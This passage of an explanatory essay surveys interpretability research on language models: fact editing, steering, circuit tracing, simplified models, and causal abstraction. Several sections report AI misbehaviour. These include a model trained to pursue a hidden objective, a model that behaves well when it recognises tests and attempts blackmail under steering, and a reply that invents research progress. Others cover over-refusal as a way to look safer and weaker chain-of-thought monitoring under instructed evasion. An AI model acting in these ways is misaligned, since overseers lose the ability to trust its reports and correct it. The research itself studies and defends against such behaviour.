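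A more specific problem is that a method may succeed on the test task but fail at the real one. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes that it is about to lie. The detector could do very well on a test made of such cases and still miss real deception. The team advises researchers to keep looking for such gaps, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, objects that it gives no way to notice when success on the test task has stopped indicating success at the real one. Some understanding of why the method works would help, because anyone who knew that the lie detector relied on explicit admissions would know not to trust it to catch other lies.

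### Editing facts and steering behaviour

If controlling a network required an explanation of it, better explanations should lead to better interventions. Researchers have tested this by trying to change the facts stored in a language model. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for the layers that store these facts. They added noise to the model's representation of a name such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer gave Paris as its location. They then restored the original activity in a few places at a time and measured how far the right answer returned. Restoring the middle layers had a large effect, so the team developed ROME, which edits a fact by changing weights in those layers.

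Peter Hase and colleagues tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For many facts, they compared how strongly each of the 28 layers of GPT-J restored the answer with how well an edit to that layer worked. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers where, judging by the first experiment, the fact did not seem to be stored. The choice of layer mattered a great deal because some layers were better places to edit than others, whatever the fact. Hase and colleagues also tried several versions of the editing task that were closer to the first experiment. Even in the most favourable version, adding that experiment's results to the choice of layer explained only about 3 percent more of the variation in success.

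The original finding could still be right, since a layer may supply a fact in normal use even if a change elsewhere can override it. Nanda told Wiblin that ROME seems to work less like replacing a record in a database than like adding ten new ones that drown out the old one. An edited model gives train directions to Rome when someone asks how to get to the Eiffel Tower, as it should if the tower had moved. But if someone says that they love the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, it may answer Rome. The edit achieved its immediate aim, but someone who thought it had replaced the old record would not expect this side effect.

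The difference matters more when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Nanda thinks that "unlearning" methods mostly suppress knowledge, and that people with full access to a model can undo this quite easily. A developer who controlled such a model's answers in tests may therefore be unable to control what others make it do once its weights are published.

An intervention can also work through a route that the network does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda described this problem in 2023. In a simple version, a network receives a number *x* and has three internal units. The first copies *x*, but nothing reads it. The second is always 0, and the third also copies *x*. The output is

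*y* = 0 × (first) + 2 × (second) + 1 × (third)

so the network returns *x* and relies entirely on the third unit. Now suppose that a researcher runs it with *x* = 1 and suspects that the information travels along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. To test this, the researcher replaces the activity along that direction with the activity from a run with *x* = 5. The first unit changes from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, while the third remains at 1. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the researcher had found where the network keeps *x*.

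The test activated a unit that is normally inactive. Switching off the first two units completely would reveal the mistake, because the network would still return *x*. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in the language model GPT-2 Small and linked them to ROME. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied that some of these cases may be reasonable explanations. A real network is harder to check than the toy one, because other parts may compensate when a researcher switches something off.

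Even a correct description of a feature may not help much in using it. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compared ways of getting two versions of the model Gemma 2 to include a given concept in their answers, using 500 concepts. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. A zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average. Fine-tuning (training the model further) scored roughly 0.6 to 0.75, and steering with sparse autoencoders scored less than 0.2.

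A later study by Dana Arad and colleagues suggests part of the reason. People usually label a feature by the inputs that activate it, but that feature may have little effect on what the model writes. When the researchers instead chose features by their effect on the output, steering improved two to three times. A label like "Texas" could therefore correctly describe when a feature activates and still be useless for control, which also requires knowing how the feature affects the output.

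### Looking for a hidden objective

Explanations may be more useful for finding out what is wrong with a model than for fixing it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not reveal. They used documents describing supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit these flaws, then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with it.

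Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. Some of the successful investigators used sparse autoencoders to find suspicious features. But the training data included documents describing the flaws, and being able to search them is a large advantage, so the result does not show how much examining the network's internals contributed. With only four teams, luck and skill may also have mattered.

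In a 2026 experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated investigators English descriptions of internal activity from their natural language autoencoders. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, reports that these investigators found the root cause, an objective the researchers had planted, more effectively than investigators without the descriptions. They could succeed without the advantage of access to the training data. This is better evidence that people can learn something they want to know from an internal explanation, because the researchers could check the answer. It does not show that every description was faithful, since an investigator may need only a few good clues.

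### Fixes found by automated researchers

The clearest recent evidence in favor of settling for what works comes from AI systems that look for ways to improve other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, harmful answers to disguised requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five copies worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small model with each method for about 30 minutes, and compared the results.

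For each of three to five tests, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on the tests, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero. Methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions were rejected.

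The best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvements carried over to a test the automated researchers had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The comparison favoured the automated researchers because their score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not improve it after seeing a result.

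Most of the fixes did not draw on what is inside the networks, and only 24 percent of the 1,601 proposed methods used steering. For disguised harmful requests, the automated researchers combined further training with edits to a direction in the network's activity that interpretability researchers had linked to refusal. For sycophancy, the winning method steered a copy of the model away from a sycophantic direction and then trained the model to imitate the copy. Both methods used a direction with a known effect, without requiring an account of the circuits that produced the behaviour.

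Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of method mattered for sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6 percent of the gap. Allowing the model to learn from a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 percent, and allowing any method, including steering, raised it to 26.4 percent. Steering may account for much of the last improvement, but that test also allowed other methods. The researchers ran each version only once, on a single small model.

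In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 could only create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour to 65 percent, close to the released version's 72 percent. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an automated system that also reduces failures such as sycophancy and political bias by fine-tuning. These results show that developers can improve a model's behaviour without first having a detailed explanation of its internals.

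It is less certain that the improvements amount to control, because control excludes unwanted side effects. When automated researchers worked on ten safety problems at once in a larger model, the highest-scoring version scored 48, compared with 21.6 for the best version that passed all the checks. The researchers rejected the higher-scoring version because it refused too many harmless requests. They had added a check for this in advance because they knew that refusing more is the easiest way for a model to look safer, but they would have had no check for a side effect that nobody had thought of.

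The scores may also stop measuring what people want. Chen and colleagues compared methods from different parts of the ranking on deception in simulated conversations, where lower scores are safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winner was better than the untrained model but not detectably better than the mid-ranked method, despite its greater progress on the original tests. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to the tests, the small model or the size of the experiment.

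Chen and colleagues limit their claims to problems that existing tests can measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry about problems for which success is hard to judge. On such problems, automated research might produce convincing results with mistakes that neither people nor machines notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, that its checks before release had not revealed such severe misalignment. It found no single root cause. The biased reasoning involved had become less common in later models. Anthropic suspects, but is not sure, that changes in training were responsible, and it has since added tests aimed at that behaviour.

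### When control shows that an explanation is right

A successful intervention is evidence for an explanation only if the intervention would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong. Bayes's rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × P(success if right) ÷ P(success if wrong)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a fact is stored in a certain layer. If edits to that layer succeed 95 percent of the time when the fact is stored there and 90 percent of the time when it is not, a successful edit raises that probability only to about 51 percent. If the second rate were 5 percent instead, the probability would rise to 95 percent. Hase and colleagues found that edits often work in layers that do not seem to store the fact, so a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact is stored.

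Detailed predictions are less likely to come true by accident. In the Dallas experiment, many disruptions could have stopped Claude from answering "Austin", but few apart from swapping Texas for California would have produced "Sacramento". Predictions about what should stay the same are just as useful. If ROME had replaced one fact with another, a mention of the Eiffel Tower should not have changed the model's answer about Obama's birthplace. If a network normally relies on a certain route, blocking that route should usually change its behaviour, unless another part takes over.

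The explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. An increase in misbehaviour after steering fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the steering had disturbed the model in a way that made misbehaviour more likely. Google DeepMind considers telling these two possibilities apart a core difficulty. It reports that several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to attempt blackmail, which it did under other steering. Researchers could compare these directions with random ones of the same strength, and check whether the steering also causes misbehaviour in situations the model had already taken to be real. The answer matters to a developer deciding whether to release the model, because the 8 percent is evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use only if the steering did not itself cause the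 misbehaviour.

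## Whether a simplified account holds on cases it was not checked against

People usually want to explain a network so that they can rely on it in untested situations. If understanding is compression, a short account that fits the known cases should often fit new ones too, as the parabola's three coefficients did. If people can understand a simplification only through the original, they cannot tell from the known cases where it will stop working. People who settle for prediction and control would test again whenever circumstances change. Researchers can test these expectations by simplifying a network's internal activity, running the network on the simplified activity and checking whether it still gives the same answers.

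### Simplifying a network and running it again

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each word they read. Each layer has a part called attention, which lets the network use information from earlier words. The network computes a list of numbers called a query for the current word and a list called a key for each earlier word. It multiplies the query and each key number by number, adds up the products for each key, and takes most of its information from the words with the highest totals.

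To explain what attention is doing, researchers have to work out what the keys and queries stand for. A key may contain 32 numbers, which is too many to plot. Researchers often collect keys and queries from many texts, find the directions along which they vary most, and keep only the first few. Alternatively, they can sort the keys into clusters and replace each key with the average of its cluster.

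Pictures of simplified keys and queries often look meaningful, but they may leave out something the network uses. To check, researchers can put the simplified versions back into the network and run the rest as usual. If its predictions stay the same, the missing details did not matter for those inputs.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tried this on a small transformer that matches brackets. In a sequence such as "([]{})", each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. They trained the network on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, then tested it on familiar arrangements with different types of bracket, on new arrangements, and on deeper nesting. The network was perfect on familiar data, almost perfect on new arrangements, and right about 75 percent of the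 time on deeper nesting.

Judging by its main directions, the network seems to work much as a programmer might have designed it. One layer counts the open brackets, and the next uses that count to find the right bracket. A simplified version that kept only four of the 32 directions in this second layer matched nearly 100 percent of the original's predictions on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, it differed considerably from the original, which still got almost everything right. A version with eight directions failed at depths of 11 and 12 in cases that the original handled correctly. Simplifying by clustering also worked less well on new data. Someone who studied only these simplified versions would have underestimated how well the network handles new cases.

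Another simplification had the opposite fault. The researchers made the network give all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket instead of dividing it among several. This version matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting. At those depths, the original often gave the correct bracket the most attention but gave the others enough to make the answer wrong. The simplification removed this cause of error, so anyone relying on it would think the network more reliable than it is.

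The familiar test sequences were much shorter than the training sequences, so length may explain part of the gap. But the simplified versions also made mistakes on new arrangements of at most 32 brackets.

### Why small details can matter later

A simplification can keep almost all the variation in a network's activity and still lose something essential. Suppose a network stores two numbers for each bracket. The first is the bracket's depth, from 1 to 4. The second is 10 if the depth is odd and −10 if it is even. If all four depths are equally common, the first number has a variance of 1.25 and the second has a variance of 100. A researcher who drops the first number keeps about 99 percent of the variation but can no longer tell depth 1 from depth 3.

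After reading "([]", the simplified network has one bracket left to close. It uses the latest opening bracket at an odd depth, which is "(", and correctly predicts ")". After "([{}]", there is also one bracket left to close, but the latest opening bracket at an odd depth is now "{", at depth 3. The network predicts "}", although that bracket is already closed. The simplification makes no mistakes when brackets are at most two deep, so testing only on such sequences would not reveal the problem.

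Friedman and colleagues found a similar but less clear-cut result. Their simplified keys preserved whether a depth was odd or even but blurred the exact depth. They suggest two reasons. First, the main directions came from 1,000 training sequences that contained no deep nesting, so any directions the network uses only for deep nesting would have been dropped. Adding deeper sequences might help, but researchers would have to know which new cases to add. Second, a feature may be weak everywhere and still be important. More data would not fix this, because the method keeps whatever varies most, whether or not the network relies on it.

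Neuroscientists had a similar problem when they studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments with bars and grids alone could not have revealed what those cells do.

The researchers repeated the test on a larger transformer that predicts the next character of computer code. They trained it on Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep, then simplified one attention head at a time, a head being one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer. The simplified versions made the same predictions as the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in its training data.

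The gap was small for spaces and Java's reserved words, which a network can often predict from the surrounding text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. The worst case was a head that seems to copy such names. When the researchers kept 16 of its 64 directions, agreement on repeated names fell to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the new languages.

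Deeper nesting made no noticeable difference in Java, although it had caused problems for the simplifications in the bracket task. The researchers suggest that code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next. So knowing how a case is new, for example that it is more deeply nested, is not enough to predict whether a simplification will fail on it. These networks were tiny compared with today's language models, so we can't infer from these results how often explanations of large models fail. The results do show that a simplification can match a network almost perfectly on familiar data and still differ seriously from it elsewhere.

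### Replacing part of a large model

Anthropic's researchers have since built simplified versions of much larger networks. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a part that processes each word's numbers separately. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for these parts, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder approximates a step of the calculation, using only a few active features to compute the step's output from its input. Researchers can then trace how the features affect one another.

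The largest substitute for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. With this substitute in place, the model's most likely next word matched the original's on 50 percent of the test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the researchers left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, because each layer of the substitute receives slightly wrong activity from the layers before it and was not trained on such activity.

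To explain the answer to a particular prompt, the researchers add back whatever the substitute got wrong. If a part of the original produces 7 and the substitute produces 5, they add an error term of 2. They also hold the attention fixed. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the explanation is right. The error term may also be quite different for another prompt.

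Ameisen and colleagues compare their method to approximating a curve near a single point. For example, the line 6*x* − 9 touches the curve *x*² at *x* = 3, where both equal 9. At *x* = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the curve 9.61, but at *x* = 10 the line gives 51 and the curve 100. Anyone who knows the formula for the curve can calculate how far the line can be trusted. With a network, the researchers have to test this by changing a feature in the original network and checking whether other features and the output change as predicted. Swapping Texas for California was one such test. According to the paper, the results generally agreed with the explanations qualitatively, with some deviations.

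The method also doesn't explain why the network attends to one word and not another. In one example, the researchers gave the model the name of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, N. The model completed the acronym with "DAG". The diagram of its calculation showed a path from each of the last three words to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". The researchers think this word mainly affected what the model attended to, which the diagram does not cover.

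Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude Haiku 3.5. This estimate reflects their judgement of whether an explanation was worth having, not how often the explanations were correct. Researchers can see that a diagram that makes no sense shouldn't be used, but they could rely on a clear one without realizing it is wrong.

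### What the remainder may contain

Sparse autoencoders leave a remainder too:

activity = sum of active features + error

If researchers keep the error in the calculation, the network behaves as before, but part of its behaviour depends on something unexplained. If they drop it, they can see how much the features do by themselves, but the network may behave differently. Anthropic's diagrams have the same problem with their error terms, because a diagram can show that an error contributed to an answer but not what produced the error.

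Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features as well as for accuracy, so some important patterns are likely to end up in the remainder. Suppose the training penalty is the squared error plus 0.3 for each active feature, and a pattern contributes 0.5 to the activity. Leaving the pattern out adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the penalty, while including it as a feature adds 0.3, so the autoencoder scores better without it, even if the network's answer depends on it.

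The English descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated also have a remainder. The size of a remainder is not a reliable measure of how much of a model researchers do not yet understand, because a remainder of any size may be unimportant or may determine the answer.

### A small part of the activity that matters a great deal

An experiment on recent Claude models shows how misleading the share of variation can be. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of a model's activity that make it more likely to say particular words, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change in the activity would affect the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

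*J* = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

*J* yields a direction for each word in the model's vocabulary. Typically only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once, and they never account for more than 10 percent of the variation in activity.

The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried the same kind of swap on 50 two-step questions, and it produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time.

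The researchers also built a fuller representation of each unspoken step by averaging the model's activity over several prompts that implied it. The word directions made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in this representation, but swapping that part produced the expected answer for 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest did so for 28 percent, and this fell to 6 percent when the researchers kept the relevant word directions from changing in response. A simplified account that left out the word directions could therefore capture at least 85 percent of the variation and still miss most of what determines these answers.

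Even so, the word directions are far from a full account of the model. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made it name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. With the same swap, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text with lines of about equal length. It broke the lines at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared among the active words, and swapping the numbers made no difference. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and the same number swap changed its answer to "65".

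Removing the most active word directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text was positive or negative. Anthropic concludes that these directions are not involved in most of what a language model does, including using correct grammar and recalling simple facts.

The method is also limited to concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses as a single unit, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them. In the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly unreadable, and the researchers do not know whether the model or their method is the cause.

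The most serious gap is that Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether a given task will use the word directions. They warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised that it no longer uses them. A developer who saw nothing suspicious in the list of active words therefore could not rule out harmful behaviour.

The directions came from ordinary text, but interventions based on them often worked on very different prompts. In one experiment, the researchers tried 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. Only 76 gave the expected answer, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly active, so the researchers could use its activity to help predict whether a swap would work, even without a complete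 account of the network.

### The reasons that a model writes down

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. This can be seen as the model's own simplified account of itself. The account leaves out almost all of the arithmetic and is much easier to read than a diagram of features.

A model can use its written reasoning to reach an answer, because it reads its earlier steps and can draw on them in later ones. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they removed the most active word directions. The model did much worse on mathematics problems that it had to answer directly, but its performance fell considerably less when it could write out its steps. They think the written steps stored intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to keep in its internal activity.

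A model's reply can also leave out things that influence its behaviour. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results, including a claim that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. Words such as "fake" and "injection" were active inside the model as it read them. Its reply did not mention these results and described invented research progress instead. Someone who read only the reply would not have known that the model had apparently recognised the results as fake.

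In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this kind of evidence had become less dependable for its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's safety overview describes a substantial decrease from GPT-5.6 in how well people can monitor the model through its chain of thought. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

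Each new model is an unchecked case, so developers have to test its written reasoning afresh. They also have to consider that a model may write differently when it has a reason to hide something. The ideal gas law doesn't have this second problem, because gas molecules move the same way whether or not anyone is relying on the law.

### Whether the limits can be known

Defenders of simplified explanations can reply that every scientific model works only within a limited range. Physicists still use the ideal gas law even though it fails at high pressure. On this view, Friedman and colleagues found the limit of such a range, which is a normal part of developing a model.

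The reply is reasonable, but physicists know why the gas law fails and what to measure to see whether a new case is within its range, and explanations of networks usually lack this advantage. The law ignores the space that molecules take up. A standard correction for this in nitrogen is about 0.039 litres per mole (a fixed number of molecules). At room temperature and ordinary pressure, a mole of gas fills about 24 litres, so the correction is less than 0.2 percent. At 100 times the pressure, the same gas has only about 0.24 litres, and the correction is about 16 percent.

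With a network, it is often unclear what to measure. Nesting depth was a good guide in the bracket task but not in Java. The simplification that gave all the attention to one bracket passed on new arrangements but failed on deeper nesting, so passing one kind of test does not guarantee passing another. The earlier sampling calculation showed that even thousands of successful trials support conclusions only about cases drawn in the same way.

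If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a network's activity unusually badly for some input, researchers have a reason to distrust its features there. They can measure this error without understanding the network, but doing so will not catch every failure. In the example with two numbers for each bracket, suppose that a researcher replaces the depth number with its average, 2.5. The error is 1.5 at depth 1 and 0.5 at depth 3. A warning based on the size of the error would flag depth 1, where the replacement is harmless, and miss depth 3, where it leads to a wrong answer.

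Critics can also mistake the cause of a failure. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that the misleading results Makelov and colleagues found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their interventions. The bracket experiment is harder to dismiss this way because it only checks whether two versions of a network give the same answers.

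A developer who can safely run the original model does not need to know beforehand which inputs the simplified version handles correctly. The developer can run both and discard the explanation whenever they disagree. This is useful for explaining what a model has just done, but less useful for predicting what it would do in a situation too dangerous to try. A developer can instead restrict the model to the kinds of input on which the explanation has been tested. That would be easy for a program that completes only Java code, but much harder for a general assistant, whose users can ask it anything.

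## Whether one system can have several good simplifications

Two simplifications can both correctly predict a network's every output and still describe different calculations. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers. One person thinks it adds the first two and then the third, while another thinks it adds the last two and then the first. Both accounts give the right total for every input, so researchers can't tell which is true by testing the network's answers. They need evidence from inside the network.

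### Swapping part of a calculation

One way to get this evidence is an interchange intervention. Researchers run a network on one input but replace part of its internal activity with the activity from another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose that a certain group of units holds the sum *x* + *y*. For the input (1, 2, 3), the network would normally answer 6. The researchers replace the activity of that group with its activity for the input (4, 5, 6). If the group does hold *x* + *y*, the network should now answer

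(4 + 5) + 3 = 12

But in this example, the answer would also be 12 if the group held *y* + *z*, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, or if it held *x* + *z*. If the replacement activity came from (4, 7, 9) instead, the network would answer 14 if the group held *x* + *y*, 17 if it held *y* + *z*, and 15 if it held *x* + *z*. One successful swap may therefore be very weak evidence of what the group holds, and a full test covers every pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, which a computer can check quickly if the network is small.

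If every swap has the effect that the simple account predicts, the account is a causal abstraction of the network. Few accounts of real networks meet this standard, so researchers usually report the share of swaps that gave the predicted answer. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) tested accounts of how GPT-2 Small adds three numbers from 1 to 10. Accounts with a partial sum were only partly accurate in layers 5 to 11, which suggests that the model gradually combines the three numbers into a total.

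A network may also spread a quantity over several units. Suppose *s* is the sum *x* + *y*, and one unit holds *s* + *z* while another holds *s* − *z*. Neither unit holds *s* by itself, but half their sum is *s*. To change *s* from 3 to 9 while *z* stays at 3, a researcher has to change the units from 6 and 0 to 12 and 6. The rule for converting between the units' activity and the quantities in the simple account is called a translation.

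This translation is linear because it only adds and subtracts fixed multiples of the units' activity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that looks at two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural account is that the network judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. Researchers could not find these judgements in separate groups of units, but found them after a rotation, which is a simple kind of linear translation.

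### Counting the explanations that fit

Interchange interventions would settle disputes if only one account of each network could pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including:

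(*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)

(*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

The researchers first looked for circuits by removing everything outside a candidate and checking whether the rest still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits that did. They then tried to label each unit in these circuits with a logical operation, and found 45,543 consistent sets of labels, an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for parts of the network where every swap gave the predicted answer. Both algorithms passed, and they could be matched to the network in 159 ways.

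A unit can have more than one label because someone has to decide how much activity counts as "true". Suppose a unit's activity is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are true. The unit computes "or" if any activity above 0.25 counts as true, but "and" if the threshold is 0.75. The rest of the network may rule out one of these labels, but often it does not.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm to the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The counts for the larger networks are too low, because the researchers could not search those networks completely.

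XOR may exaggerate the problem. It has only four possible inputs, apart from random noise that the researchers added, so a test can't rule out many explanations. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, although the decrease levelled off after four operations. But the problem remained in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

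There are also reasons to expect rival circuits in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. Part of the reason is that there are so many possible circuits. Just 20 components can form about a million subsets, and many of these must therefore push the model towards an answer by almost the same amount. If the answer leads its competitors by a clear margin, small differences between the subsets will not change it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of units in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

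Two teams can also find different circuits without disagreeing about how the network works, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes. Suppose one team breaks parts one at a time, and the other repairs them one at a time in a broken network. If either of two parts is enough by itself, the first team will miss them because breaking one makes no difference, but the second will find them because repairing one brings the answer back. If both parts are necessary, the first team will find them because breaking either one ruins the answer, but the second will miss them because repairing only one does not bring it back.

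Other differences are harder to reconcile. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that researchers make when they look for a circuit, using only options that an expert could defend. The resulting circuits did not all do the same thing. A company required to explain its model to a regulator could therefore choose the most flattering explanation without breaking any accepted rule of analysis.

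### When the translation does the work

Leibniz observed that some curve passes through any set of points if its rule may be as complicated as one likes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem with causal abstraction. It proves that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, if the translation between the two may be as complicated as necessary.

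The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as sentences are. Different inputs must never produce the same activity in any layer, and each layer must be capable of activity that leads to each possible output. The network must also have enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, though they acknowledge exceptions.

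A network that has memorised the total for each of 1,000 inputs, without ever computing *x* + *y*, shows why the result holds. Each input produces its own pattern of activity, so a translation can include a table that identifies the input from the activity. A researcher might want to take the sum *x* + *y* from the run on (4, 7, 9), which is 11, and insert it into the run on (1, 2, 3). The translation uses its table to identify the third number in the second run as 3, adds 3 to 11, and inserts activity that makes the network output 14. The output matches the simple account's prediction because the translation did the addition.

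The proof does not cover untrained networks, because they can't perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested these separately, using language models and sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to work out who receives it. When the translation was a neural network, 100 percent of swaps gave the predicted answer, even in models with random weights. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, a different untrained network reached more than 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

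A powerful translation did not always succeed. One algorithm for the task with two pairs, which starts by copying the first object, stayed at about 50 percent under every translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect their translation was still too small for this algorithm.

These results make the paradox about simplifications precise. In the main experiment on pairs of objects, the translation between the algorithm and the network had ten layers, while the network had three. A reader could easily follow the algorithm, which compares each pair and then compares the results. But to see how it related to the network, they would have to follow a translation at least as complicated as the network. The translation in the proof also requires perfect information about the network, so nobody could use it to learn about a network they did not already fully know.

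### Choosing between explanations

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, and the language model experiments give it some support. Under linear translations, the share of successful swaps in the largest model rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, which suggests that the linear translation was detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. The share of successful swaps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear translation may have performed part of the task itself. Limiting translations can also hide things that are there, since some small networks store sequences in a form that no linear translation captures.

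Even a very small translation can contain part of a calculation. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that checks whether the first pair of objects matches and separately works out the final answer from all four objects in one step. It never compares the second pair alone, but if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too. A translation that includes this inference makes the circuit appear to compare each pair in turn. They argue that which translations to allow should depend on what people want from the explanation.

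Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even a rotation can be misleading. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, and add a unit that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. Suppose this unit is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, while another unit, which registers number, is −0.5 for singular subjects. The model writes "are" whenever the number unit is above 0. A researcher takes an equal blend of the two units from a sentence about a woman and transfers it to a sentence about a man. This adds 1 to each unit, so the number unit rises to 0.5 and the model writes "are". The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses the subject's sex to choose the verb.

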